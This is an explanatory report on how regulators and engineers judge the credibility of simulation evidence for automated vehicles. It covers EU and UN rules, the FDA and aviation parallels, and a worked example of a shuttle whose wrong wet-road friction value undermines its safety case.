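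Tests like these can reveal large simulation errors. In an earlier example, a simulated car stopped from 50 km/h in 16.2 metres, but the real one needed 23.0. An authority that placed a dummy 20 metres away would find the error in one run. Rare failures are easier to miss. Even if the authority ran 100 independent tests drawn at random from real driving and saw no failures, it could conclude from the 3/n rule only that, with 95% confidence, the car fails in fewer than 3% of encounters. The official tests are not chosen at random, so they support an even weaker claim about the overall failure rate.

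The minimum tests are also fairly undemanding. The pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h, which is walking pace, while a child chasing a ball may run at more than twice that speed. The authority can ask for additional scenarios within the car's operational design domain, so a good assessor can fill this gap. How often assessors do so will depend on their time and expertise.

### The 2026 amendment

Since 2022, EU law has allowed up to 1,500 registrations per year of each type of driverless vehicle under a small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for larger numbers, starting with automated valet parking. The European Commission adopted it on 3 March 2026, and it took effect later that month.

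The amendment adds an annex for valet parking. It limits the car to 30 km/h and requires it to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. The annex lists where testers should put an object in front of the car, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps. The manufacturer specifies the size of this object, called the *smallest relevant object*, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. If the manufacturer overestimates what its sensors can detect, a test with a real object of that size may expose the mistake. If it specifies too large an object, the standard tests will not show how the car responds to a smaller child.

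The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for valet parking, but the amendment did not change the rules on simulation credibility, so the manufacturer still proposes how accurate its simulator has to be. An authority could, for example, require the car to stop at least half a metre from a pedestrian and then receive simulated evidence from a toolchain with a tolerance of a metre. The authority would have to notice that the tolerance is larger than the required distance.

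### The status of the UN rules

The UN has two sets of rules for driverless cars, which news reports described as global rules adopted in June 2026. The two sets have similar technical content but different legal status, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958, under which members recognise each other's approvals | 1998, under which members develop shared technical rules |
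| June 2026 | The UN forum adopted the text | Members established it by vote on 24 June |
| Position in October 2026 | Waiting for possible objections | In the UN's global registry |
| Next step | Could take effect at the end of January 2027 | Each country decides how to put it into national law |

The forum adopted the text of Regulation 185 at its session of 22–26 June (UNECE, 2026), but that did not bring it into force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) formally notified the countries in the 1958 agreement. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and it would take effect on the day it counts as adopted. It would not apply to any country that had objected or had said it would not apply the regulation from that date.

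The global technical regulation has passed its vote. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) lists the supporters as Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote does not bind manufacturers in those places. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin a national process to adopt all or part of a global regulation, and to explain in writing if it decides that it cannot.

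### What the UN rules ask of simulators

Both UN texts depend less on fixed tests than traditional vehicle rules do. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Japan's representative explains that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release. They also set the required level of safety in general terms, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as freedom from unreasonable risk and driving at least as well as a competent and careful human.

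A late change to the global regulation, published by UNECE as a proposal in June 2026, made the rules on simulators more explicit. The new paragraph 5.2.1.8.1 requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Covering each toolchain matters because a manufacturer may use a fast simulator to search for failures and a detailed one to check braking. A general statement that the company's simulation is accurate would not show which simulator could support a claim about pedestrians at night.

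This provision makes a warning less likely to get lost between the specialist who built a model and the manager who reads the results. It only covers known limitations. If nobody realises that the simulated rain leaves out spray from lorries, the document won't mention it.

According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft also requires manufacturers to state their assumptions, estimate numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. It sets no required level of fidelity, but quality has to be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and would benefit from stricter accuracy requirements. London writes that the whole industry finds it extremely difficult to compare toolchains, because accuracy depends so much on how somebody configures a simulator, and suggests that this is probably why the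 rules contain no threshold. A group at the standards association ASAM is working on common measures of simulation quality.

Car manufacturers have criticised the same provisions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the companies selling cars in the United States, supported the global regulation but called its simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive". It objected in particular to rules on individual staff qualifications. It also complained that the draft has no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so testing could go on indefinitely.

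The second complaint is stronger. The rules cover documentation in detail but include very little on how accurate the simulator must be, so a manufacturer could spend heavily on records and still not know whether an assessor will accept its results. The obvious remedy is to set a numerical limit for each use, but that would make the rules more prescriptive, and nobody yet has the evidence to set such limits for most perception tests. The rules on staff are easier to defend because many of the errors described earlier came from people using a model without knowing what it left out, which a check on the finished software would not catch.

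### Confirmatory tests and draft guidance

The UN rules also let an assessor carry out *confirmatory tests*, which check the claims in the safety case. According to the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of the rules, the assessor chooses the scenario based on the system, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. Virtual tests should stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain.

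That restriction is reasonable, since a result from outside the toolchain's scope would mean little, but it also limits what a virtual check can find. Suppose the assessor uses the manufacturer's own toolchain to run 200 new pedestrian crossings. The tests could reveal that the manufacturer had reported only favourable scenarios, or that its results change from run to run, but not that the toolchain itself contains an error, such as simulated brakes that are too strong.

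A confirmatory track test could expose simulation errors. But the June amendment to the global regulation applies certain paragraphs when such testing "is conducted or required", which suggests it is not always compulsory. EU law is firmer, because the authority must conduct or witness physical tests before it approves a vehicle. Countries that adopt the UN rules can choose how much physical checking to do, and their choice may matter more for simulation errors than the wording about documents.

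The UN forum's working groups have drafted guidance to help manufacturers and assessors apply both sets of rules in the same way. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) sets the text of the rules beside explanations and examples, and covers simulation credibility and confirmatory testing. According to another UNECE summary, it adds no new obligations. The guidance can therefore suggest what good validation looks like, but a manufacturer could use another method.

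UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that the guidance will go to the forum for possible adoption in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 could take effect. The first assessors may therefore have only a draft to help them judge simulators.

Some basic questions are also open. In May 2026, up to 55 specialists met to discuss virtual testing in other vehicle rules, and most wanted to base it on the new ADS rules. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists what they still had to agree on, including uncertainty, safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills auditors need. Assessors need guidance on these matters most.

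### A standard for virtual test environments

A new international document, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, offers a more uniform method for qualifying what it calls *virtual test environments*, the simulated settings in which developers test automated vehicles. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (November 2026), the document provides for qualification at three levels: the environment's performance, its development process, and its use.

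All three checks are useful for the braking simulator. A performance check could compare its stopping distances with real ones. A check on the development process could establish where the friction value came from and who reviews changes. A check on usage could reveal that an engineer had run the simulator at 100 km/h, although the developer had validated it only up to 50 km/h. This broader qualification could therefore catch the wrong friction value that tool qualification alone might miss.

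The document covers the test environment as a whole, so a qualification would not in itself show that a particular radar or tyre model is accurate. A developer who moved a radar model from a qualified environment to another one would need new evidence for the model. Like ISO/PAS 8800, the document is a publicly available specification, not a full standard. According to Highways News, it can support the evidence for approval under Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

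Learned simulators may need further work. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which contributed to the document, welcomed it but said he looked forward to it covering the latest advances in simulation methods. The document's three levels would still be useful for a world model. A developer could record the training data and restrict the model to scenes like those already checked. Showing good performance in a flood or an unusual crash would be as difficult as before.

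### Medical devices

Medicine has a more developed way of deciding how much evidence a simulation needs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set it out in its 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational modelling in medical-device submissions. The guidance builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

A manufacturer first states the question the simulation will help answer and exactly how it will use the model. It then judges the *model risk*, which depends on two things. *Model influence* is how much the decision relies on the simulation compared with other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious the harm could be if the decision is wrong. The greater the model risk, the stronger the evidence should be.

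Suppose a company simulates how much a metal implant heats up in an MRI scanner. If it also measures the heating in a laboratory, the simulation has less influence, and a moderate error may do little harm. If the company uses the simulation to skip those measurements, it needs much stronger evidence that the software is accurate. It also needs better evidence for an implant that could burn a patient's heart than for one that might become slightly warm under the skin.

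The FDA applied similar reasoning long before the guidance. In 2008 it accepted a computer simulation of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of software that controls insulin doses. The simulation results helped determine whether the software could go on to human trials. Those trials, held under medical supervision, could still reveal problems that had not appeared in the simulation before the product went on sale.

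The EU's driving rules use almost the same two factors, but mainly to decide whether a model needs a credibility assessment at all. The medical approach uses them to set how demanding each part of the assessment should be. For the braking simulator, a medical assessor would probably accept rough validation if every important result were repeated on a track, and ask for a close match if the simulation replaced the track tests. EU assessors could reason the same way, though their regulation gives them less guidance.

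V&V 40 does not set a universal accuracy limit either. The manufacturer proposes goals, and the regulator's reviewers decide whether those goals are good enough. The FDA guidance is meant for models based on physics or biological mechanisms, not for stand-alone machine-learning models. A developer who used a neural network to generate synthetic scans could borrow the guidance's questions about influence and consequence, but would find little advice on validating the network.

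### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses simulated evidence through its guidance on the data used to train and test machine-learning systems. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects an applicant to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that the data are complete and representative of those conditions. A million synthetic runway images would therefore be weak evidence if none showed the glare that real cameras capture at sunset. The paper is guidance for early projects, and EASA has since begun turning its approach into more formal material.

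Aviation also has older standards for the simulators that train airline pilots. They list the manoeuvres to compare with flight data and the largest difference allowed in each. For example, the radius of the simulated aircraft's tightest turn on the ground must be within 0.9 metres or 20% of the real one. Inspectors can run the tests on the simulator and return to repeat them.

Regulators can set these figures because an aircraft type handles in much the same way on every flight, and manufacturers measure its handling carefully. Braking and steering tests for cars could follow this example. Such a list would be much harder to write for a street scene, where a network's response may depend on a pedestrian's coat, the light and the parked cars behind. A fixed list also does not guarantee accuracy. The Boeing 737 MAX training simulators, for example, reproduced the hand-wheel force incorrectly.

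### Who sets the limits and who can check

The table compares the regimes on two questions that largely determine whether an outsider could find a simulation error.

| Regime | Who decides how accurate the simulator must be | What an assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | The manufacturer, which has to justify its choice | Review the handbook and run physical tests; must conduct or witness some tests of the vehicle |
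| UN rules for automated driving | The manufacturer, in proportion to the risk | Assess the safety case and run virtual or physical confirmatory tests |
| FDA guidance | The manufacturer proposes and FDA reviewers judge | Review the evidence and ask for more |
| Pilot-training simulators | The regulator, for each listed manoeuvre | Run the listed tests on the simulator |

The EU's credibility rules give the authority an explicit right to run physical tests but not to rerun the manufacturer's simulations. Physical tests are more valuable because they can expose errors in the simulator, but reruns would also help. An assessor who repeated 50 randomly chosen simulations could find results that change between runs, missing pedestrians, or a result from the wrong software version. This should take little work if the manufacturer has kept its old versions in working order, as the rules on storage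 and repeatability imply.

The assessor also needs enough skill to use these powers, because a handbook of several hundred pages offers little protection if its reader cannot tell which assumption is dangerous. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to judge a system across the full range of complex driving. It uses this doubt to argue against heavy requirements, but the same doubt could equally support training more assessors.

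The EU's credibility rules require the manufacturer to give its handbook to the authority but not to publish it. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of it private, since it may describe their sensors and software in detail, and the Alliance also raised confidentiality as a concern about the UN rules. A short public summary could omit those details and still list the conditions the toolchain covers, the number of paired tests and how often the verdicts disagreed. Researchers could then compare manufacturers, and assessors would have some idea of what tolerance is normal.

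### Leaving uncertainty until after approval

Regulators argue that they can accept imperfect simulators because no approval depends on simulation alone. Simulation covers many situations, track tests check some of them physically, and road tests include events that nobody planned. After approval, monitoring covers far more driving than any test programme could. Each method can find errors that the others miss. For example, a track test can reveal wrong brake settings, and months on public roads can reveal pedestrian behaviour that no engineer imagined.

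EU manufacturers must report safety-critical events to the authorities without delay and show each year that their vehicles' record is consistent with the safety assessed before approval. The annual comparison is valuable because it tests the simulated evidence against real use and may show that the evidence was wrong when the authority accepted it.

The objection is that the public then bears some remaining uncertainty. This uncertainty is greatest for rare, dangerous events. For these, simulation may provide almost the only evidence before approval, and the first physical test may be an accident.

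Monitoring finds such a fault sooner in a larger fleet, but the fault also does more harm there. Suppose a hidden simulation error causes one serious failure per 100 million kilometres, and each vehicle drives 50,000 kilometres a year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, the most the EU's small-series scheme allows in a type's first year, would drive 75 million kilometres a year. It would have an average of 0.75 such failures a year and a 47% chance (e⁻⁰·⁷⁵) of none in a given year. A fleet of 50,000 would have about 25 a year, or one every two weeks.

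The small fleet limits the harm, but a first year without incidents is little evidence that this fault is absent. The large fleet would reveal the fault within weeks, but people could be hurt while the manufacturer was still looking for the cause. An authority could let a fleet grow in steps, with each increase depending on how well the road record matched the simulated predictions. The EU's limit of 1,500 has kept early fleets small, but it is the same for every type of vehicle, however well the manufacturer has validated its simulator.

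## How a simulator error spreads through a safety case

Developers usually use a simulated result more than once. It supports a claim in the safety case, that claim supports a broader one, and engineers may also use the result to set requirements for other parts of the vehicle. One wrong number in a simulator can therefore weaken arguments that seem unrelated to it.

### A safety case for a shuttle

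Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles between a railway station and a hospital, at up to 30 km/h, on dry and wet roads but not on ice. The top claim of its safety case is that the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route, and four narrower claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Detection: the shuttle recognises pedestrians early enough to stop | Simulated braking showed that 12 metres is enough, and the detector recognises people at 12 metres in real images |
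| Braking: it stops in time on dry and wet roads | 20,000 simulated stops and 60 real stops on a dry track |
| Rare scenarios: it copes with people who run out or turn back | 600,000 simulated scenarios, some of them repeated in a second simulator |
| Backup: a separate monitor brakes if the main software does not | Simulated software failures, which also set the distance at which the monitor acts |

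A simulated result supports a claim about the real shuttle only if the simulation represents reality well enough for that use. Developers often leave this further claim unwritten. For braking, the company could write it as "at up to 30 km/h, on dry or wet asphalt, the simulated stopping distance is at most 2 metres shorter than the real one". A reviewer who reads that sentence can ask to see the wet-road measurements, but may not notice that none exist if the claim is left unwritten.

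Two sets of guidance from the University of York include this claim in their templates for safety arguments. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) covers single learned components such as the shuttle's detector, and *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole vehicle. Both require an argument that the test platform is representative enough of the real one. In the SACE template, the evidence for this is the verification plan, which lists the tests and explains why the test environment is suitable. That explanation still needs supporting measurements, because a plan can give good reasons for trusting a tyre model that nobody has checked.

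*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) suggests example conditions for relying on simulation: justifiable fidelity, high enough coverage of scenarios, and a "non-zero" amount of real-world testing to validate the simulator. The last condition is too weak on its own, because the shuttle company meets it with 60 stops on a dry track.

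### One wrong friction value

In the simulator's tyre model, the friction coefficient for wet asphalt is 0.6, which lets the virtual shuttle brake at about 6 metres per second squared. On the real route it is 0.4, which allows about 4. At 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), with half a second before the brakes engage, the stopping distances are

simulated: 8.3 × 0.5 + 8.3² / (2 × 6) ≈ 10.0 metres

real: 8.3 × 0.5 + 8.3² / (2 × 4) ≈ 12.8 metres

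The engineers had added a 2-metre safety margin to the simulated distance, so they required the detector to recognise pedestrians at 12 metres. The error is larger than that margin. If the detector recognises someone at exactly 12 metres on a wet road, the shuttle hits that person at about 9 km/h.

The detector's test results on real images are still correct, but they show that the detector meets a requirement that was wrong. With the same margin, the detector would need to recognise people at about 15 metres. A reviewer looking for simulated evidence could easily overlook these tests, because they used real photographs.

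The backup monitor has the same problem. The engineers set it to brake when a person is 11 metres away and the main software has not reacted. In the simulator, the shuttle stops with a metre to spare, but on the real wet road it hits the person at about 14 km/h. The monitor's threshold came from the same tyre model, so the error affects it even if its code is flawless and completely separate from the main software.

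| Evidence | Depends on the wet friction value? | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 12-metre recognition requirement | Yes | Too short by almost 3 metres |
| Detector tests on real images | Through the requirement | Correct, but for the wrong distance |
| Simulated stops | Yes, on wet roads | Wet results lose their value |
| Real stops on a dry track | No | Still good evidence, but only for dry roads |
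| Simulated rare scenarios | Yes, on wet roads | Wet passes are doubtful |
| Repeats in the second simulator | Yes, because the team copied the tyre settings | Agreement on wet roads means little |
| Backup monitor's threshold | Yes | The monitor brakes too late |

All four claims and the top claim lose support for wet roads. The narrower claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe on dry roads still has support.

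### Evidence that only looks independent

Five items in the table depend directly on one number. Suppose an assessor thinks that each of the five has a 5% chance of being misleading. If they were independent, the chance that all five mislead at once would be

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about one in 3 million. But if there is a 2% chance that the friction value is badly wrong, there is at least a 2% chance that all five are misleading on wet roads.

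A diagram of the safety case may not show that pieces of evidence share a dependence. Engineers often draw safety arguments in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), with claims at the top, evidence at the bottom and links between them. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that the notation's meaning remains largely informal, including how to combine pieces of evidence that may depend on each other. Five boxes of evidence under a claim can therefore look like five independent reasons to believe it when they are not. The company can find shared dependences by listing the models, parameters and scenario sources behind each box and looking for repeats.

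Using one simulator for many tests is normal and often sensible. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo ran each candidate release through a set of scenarios on one virtual test platform and combined the results into measures of collisions and serious injuries. A common platform makes releases easier to compare, but an error in it could affect every scenario. Waymo also uses evidence from real driving, and in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) it rejects basing a release decision entirely on either simulation or real driving.

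### Defeaters

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of an argument a *defeater*. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds, and the table shows how each applies to the shuttle's braking claim.

| Kind | What it challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The shuttle hit a dummy on a wet track |
| Undermining | The evidence | The wet friction value came from a textbook and not from this route |
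| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The shuttle could pass every simulated test and still fail, because the simulator has no standing water |

Finding a rebutting defeater usually takes a physical test or an accident. A reviewer can raise the other two kinds at a desk, before anyone gets hurt. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for making safety cases more rigorous, asks developers to search for defeaters systematically instead of waiting for a reviewer to think of them.

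The same approach has a strict rule for unresolved doubts, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies to advanced AI systems. Until the developer resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. If the doubt proves justified, the developer must change the argument or the system, and may have to take a system already in use out of service. The rule applies even when the doubt concerns one number in a settings file, because while the wet friction value is in question, the company has no good evidence that its shuttle can stop in the rain.

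Developers also need to record the doubts they dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record that includes the reason for raising or dismissing a defeater, the assumption behind that judgement, and how much the defeater could weaken the argument. The shuttle team might have dismissed a doubt about friction because the city had just resurfaced the road. If a card recorded that assumption, an engineer could reopen the question when the surface wore down or the company added a street with old asphalt.

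### A separate argument for the simulator

A safety case becomes hard to read if every claim about the shuttle also contains a discussion of tyre models. Hawkins and colleagues put such discussions in separate *confidence arguments*. A black square in the main diagram marks each place where the reader needs one. The shuttle's case could have a single confidence argument for wet braking, with a black square at all five items that depend on it, so that readers can find those items if the argument fails.

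Wilsdorf, Zschaler and colleagues (2024) write that nobody can prove that a complex simulation model is fully valid, but that structured confidence arguments can reduce the uncertainty about whether it suits its purpose. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) proposed writing an assurance case for epidemic models, which governments were then using for urgent decisions.

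Estimates of uncertainty make these arguments much more useful. Suppose the shuttle team measures braking at 20 wet places on the route and gets an average of 4.0 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The team could set requirements from a value two standard deviations below the average, 3.2, which gives a stopping distance of 15.0 metres at 30 km/h. The team would justify that range in the confidence argument. A later measurement of 3.7 would not invalidate the safety case, but one of 2.5 would show that the range was too narrow.

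### When the error turns up after approval

Suppose the shuttle company discovers that the friction value was wrong eight months after approval, with 40 shuttles in service. It should restrict operation immediately, because it may rain before the analysis is finished. Lowering the wet-road limit to 20 km/h would let the shuttle stop within 7.6 metres even at 3.2 metres per second squared, well inside the 11 metres at which the backup monitor acts.

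The engineers then need to find every result that used the wrong value. Perhaps 150,000 of the company's simulated runs were on wet roads. In a straight stop from 30 km/h or less, the error shortens the simulated stopping distance by at most 3 metres, so the engineers can start by repeating the runs that ended with less than 3 metres to spare. They should also repeat a random sample of the others, since a shuttle that stops later may get in the way of a car or cyclist that it avoided in the original run.

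They can use the direction of the error to decide which results to distrust. Too much simulated grip makes collisions look less likely, so the simulated passes are more doubtful than the failures. But hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, and the virtual shuttle braked harder than the real one can on a wet road, so the simulated falls may be false alarms.

Besides correcting the friction value and rerunning the tests, the engineers have to recalculate the recognition distance and the monitor's threshold, then test the detector again at the new distance. If the company trained the shuttle's controller in the same simulator, the controller may need retraining too. If the new measurements hold up, the company could later raise the wet-road limit to 25 km/h. The shuttle would then typically stop in 9.5 metres, which is 2.5 metres short of a person the detector recognises at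 12 metres.

The company should tell the approval authority what was wrong, how large the effect is and when the new results will be ready. If a supplier provided the tyre model, the supplier should warn its other customers.

### A documented case from nuclear power

Operators of American nuclear plants use computer models to show that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 °F if a pipe broke. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets this limit and gives a detailed procedure for handling errors found in a model after the regulator has accepted it.

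The operator must estimate how much the error changes the calculated peak temperature. At least once a year, it must report any errors that affect the temperature. If the change exceeds 50 °F, the operator must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. If the corrected temperature exceeds the limit, the operator must propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance.

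The 50 °F threshold also applies to the sum of several errors, ignoring their signs, so errors of +30 °F and −30 °F count as 60 °F. This is sensible because errors that cancel in one accident scenario may add up in another. A rule for the shuttle could work the same way, with a threshold of half a metre of stopping distance.

The procedure faced a serious test in 2011. Nuclear fuel conducts heat less well as it ages, and the supplier Westinghouse's models did not fully account for this. The US regulator, the NRC, had alerted the industry to the problem in 2009. In December 2011 Westinghouse reported that, at one plant, the effect could raise the peak temperature in the worst accident by more than 100 °F. The NRC warned that the error could push the results for several plants over the limit.

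The NRC then asked the owners of 11 reactors for information by 19 March 2012, according to Power Magazine. Another reactor, Watts Bar 1, used the same methods, but its calculated temperature was below 2,000 °F, and the NRC sent the plant's staff a message about the problem only for their awareness. The regulator could set these priorities because it knew which reactors used the model and how much margin each had. Letters listed by the NRC show that the operator of four of the 11 reactors sent its 30-day report on 16 March, and that the regulator closed its evaluation in November.

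Westinghouse and the regulator said the error was not an immediate safety concern, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NRC Asks Owners of 11 Westinghouse Fueled Nuclear Plants*. The delay is still a warning, since more than two years passed between the first alert and the report of a 100 °F effect. In 2014 a second supplier, AREVA, reported a defect in how two of its programs modelled thermal conductivity, so different companies' models can evidently have trouble with the same physics. TMIA's *ECCS Computer Codes wrong for Davis Besse and TMI* (2014) reproduces AREVA's notice.

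None of these models involved AI. The procedure would transfer fairly well to a shuttle's brakes, where engineers can express an error in metres. It would be harder to apply to a detector, because a small change in the simulated rain might leave most pedestrians as easy to detect as before but hide a few completely.

### The records this requires

The shuttle company can find its 150,000 wet runs only if it can trace each result to the version and set-up that produced it, as the EU rules require. The set-up includes the parameter file that holds the friction value. Hawkins and colleagues also ask for a log of who did what and when, which problems occurred during testing, and how the team fixed them. A fix made to get a test working may be the source of an error.

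Records of runs do not show how engineers used the results, so the company also needs to record that the 12-metre requirement and the monitor's threshold were based on the simulated braking distance. Otherwise, an engineer could repeat every affected run and leave both numbers unchanged in the shuttles.

Paterson and colleagues add a log of *deployment assumptions*, such as the type of sensor, the type of computer and the inputs the component is likely to receive. For the shuttle, the log could include the tyres. If the company then switched to a cheaper brand, the entry would prompt someone to check the friction value again.

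### Checking predictions against field data

A safety case contains predictions, which a developer can write down before release and later compare with events on the road. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo does this by treating its acceptance criteria as predicted values until deployment and then analysing how the cars performed.

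Near misses are useful for this comparison because they are more common than collisions. Suppose the simulation predicts that the 40 shuttles will stop within a metre of a pedestrian 12 times a year, but they actually do so 25 times. If the prediction were right, the chance of 25 or more would be less than one in 1,000, so the company should look for an error.

Even if the simulation correctly predicts 12 near misses, it can underestimate the risk of each encounter with a pedestrian. If it assumed 60,000 encounters and the shuttles had only 20,000, each encounter was three times as risky as predicted. The company therefore has to compare the number of encounters as well as incidents, and to count wet and dry days separately.

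Collisions are too rare for the company to learn much from them, as with the small fleets allowed under the EU scheme. Suppose the simulation predicts one serious collision per 10 million kilometres, and the shuttles drive 1.2 million kilometres in their first year. The chance of a year without a serious collision is 89% if the prediction is right, and still 55% if the true rate is five times higher. A collision-free year with little rain would provide almost no evidence about braking on wet roads.

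*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes a similar point about much larger programmes. Its hypothetical developer has 10 billion simulated miles based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and 10 million miles of road tests to validate the simulator. Some events are too rare to appear in the recordings, so they may be missing from the simulation too, but a large fleet will eventually meet them.

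Direct measurements can expose an error much sooner. A shuttle can record its deceleration each time it brakes hard in the rain, and a dozen stops at about 4 metres per second squared would contradict a simulator that predicts 6. The racetrack study suggests that gentle stops would not reveal the error.

Some published comparisons mix real and simulated events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) lists every collision and minor contact during Waymo's operations, along with simulated contacts that would probably have happened if the human operator had not taken over. Including the simulated contacts gives a fuller picture of risk than counting collisions alone. But they cannot be used to test the simulator, because the operator's intervention prevented the real outcome that would have confirmed or refuted its prediction.

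Field data can also reveal a hazard that nobody had simulated. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, it sometimes identified a cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue. The developers had not considered this hazard during design and had to reopen their hazard analysis. Comparing predicted and observed error rates might not have revealed the problem, because the diagnosis itself was correct.

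### Matching the effort to the weight of each result

Storing the details of 600,000 simulated runs is easier than tracing and justifying every one, which a developer could reasonably say nobody can do. If the software automatically saves a 2-kilobyte record of the versions and settings for each run, the records take up about 1.2 gigabytes in total. The simulator can recreate the images and sensor data later, provided that it is deterministic and the company keeps the old version working.

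Justifying the models takes far more work, because people have to take measurements and defend their choices. They can match this effort to how much the safety case depends on each result.

| Use of the result | Reasonable effort |
|---|---|
| Looking for faults, with each one confirmed on a track | Automatic records only |
| Comparing two software versions | Automatic records, plus a check for flaky tests |
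| Supporting a claim that also has strong physical evidence | A short argument for the models that matter most |
| Setting a requirement or threshold, or replacing a physical test | Measured parameters, uncertainty estimates and a full confidence argument |

Ryan and colleagues similarly recommend asking both how far a simulation can be trusted and how far it needs to be. For the shuttle, the list of shared dependencies shows how far the simulation needs to be trusted. The wet friction value affects all four claims, so it is worth measuring physically. Thirty wet stops at 10 to 15 minutes each would take five to seven and a half hours, far less than correcting two requirements and repeating thousands of tests after approval. The colour of the hospital's walls may affect only the virtual camera images, and a quick check can show whether it changes the detector's results.

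Keeping the argument up to date during development also saves work. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends building the safety argument alongside the vehicle and revising both together. An engineer who derives the 12-metre requirement can record its source in a minute, while someone trying to trace that source two years later may need days and might still get it wrong.

Ranking results by weight can miss parameters that the simulator leaves out, because the company works out which parameters matter by varying them in the simulator. If the simulator has no standing water, for example, standing water will never rank near the top. The company should therefore spend part of its track time on ordinary tests chosen at random, including some ranked as unimportant.
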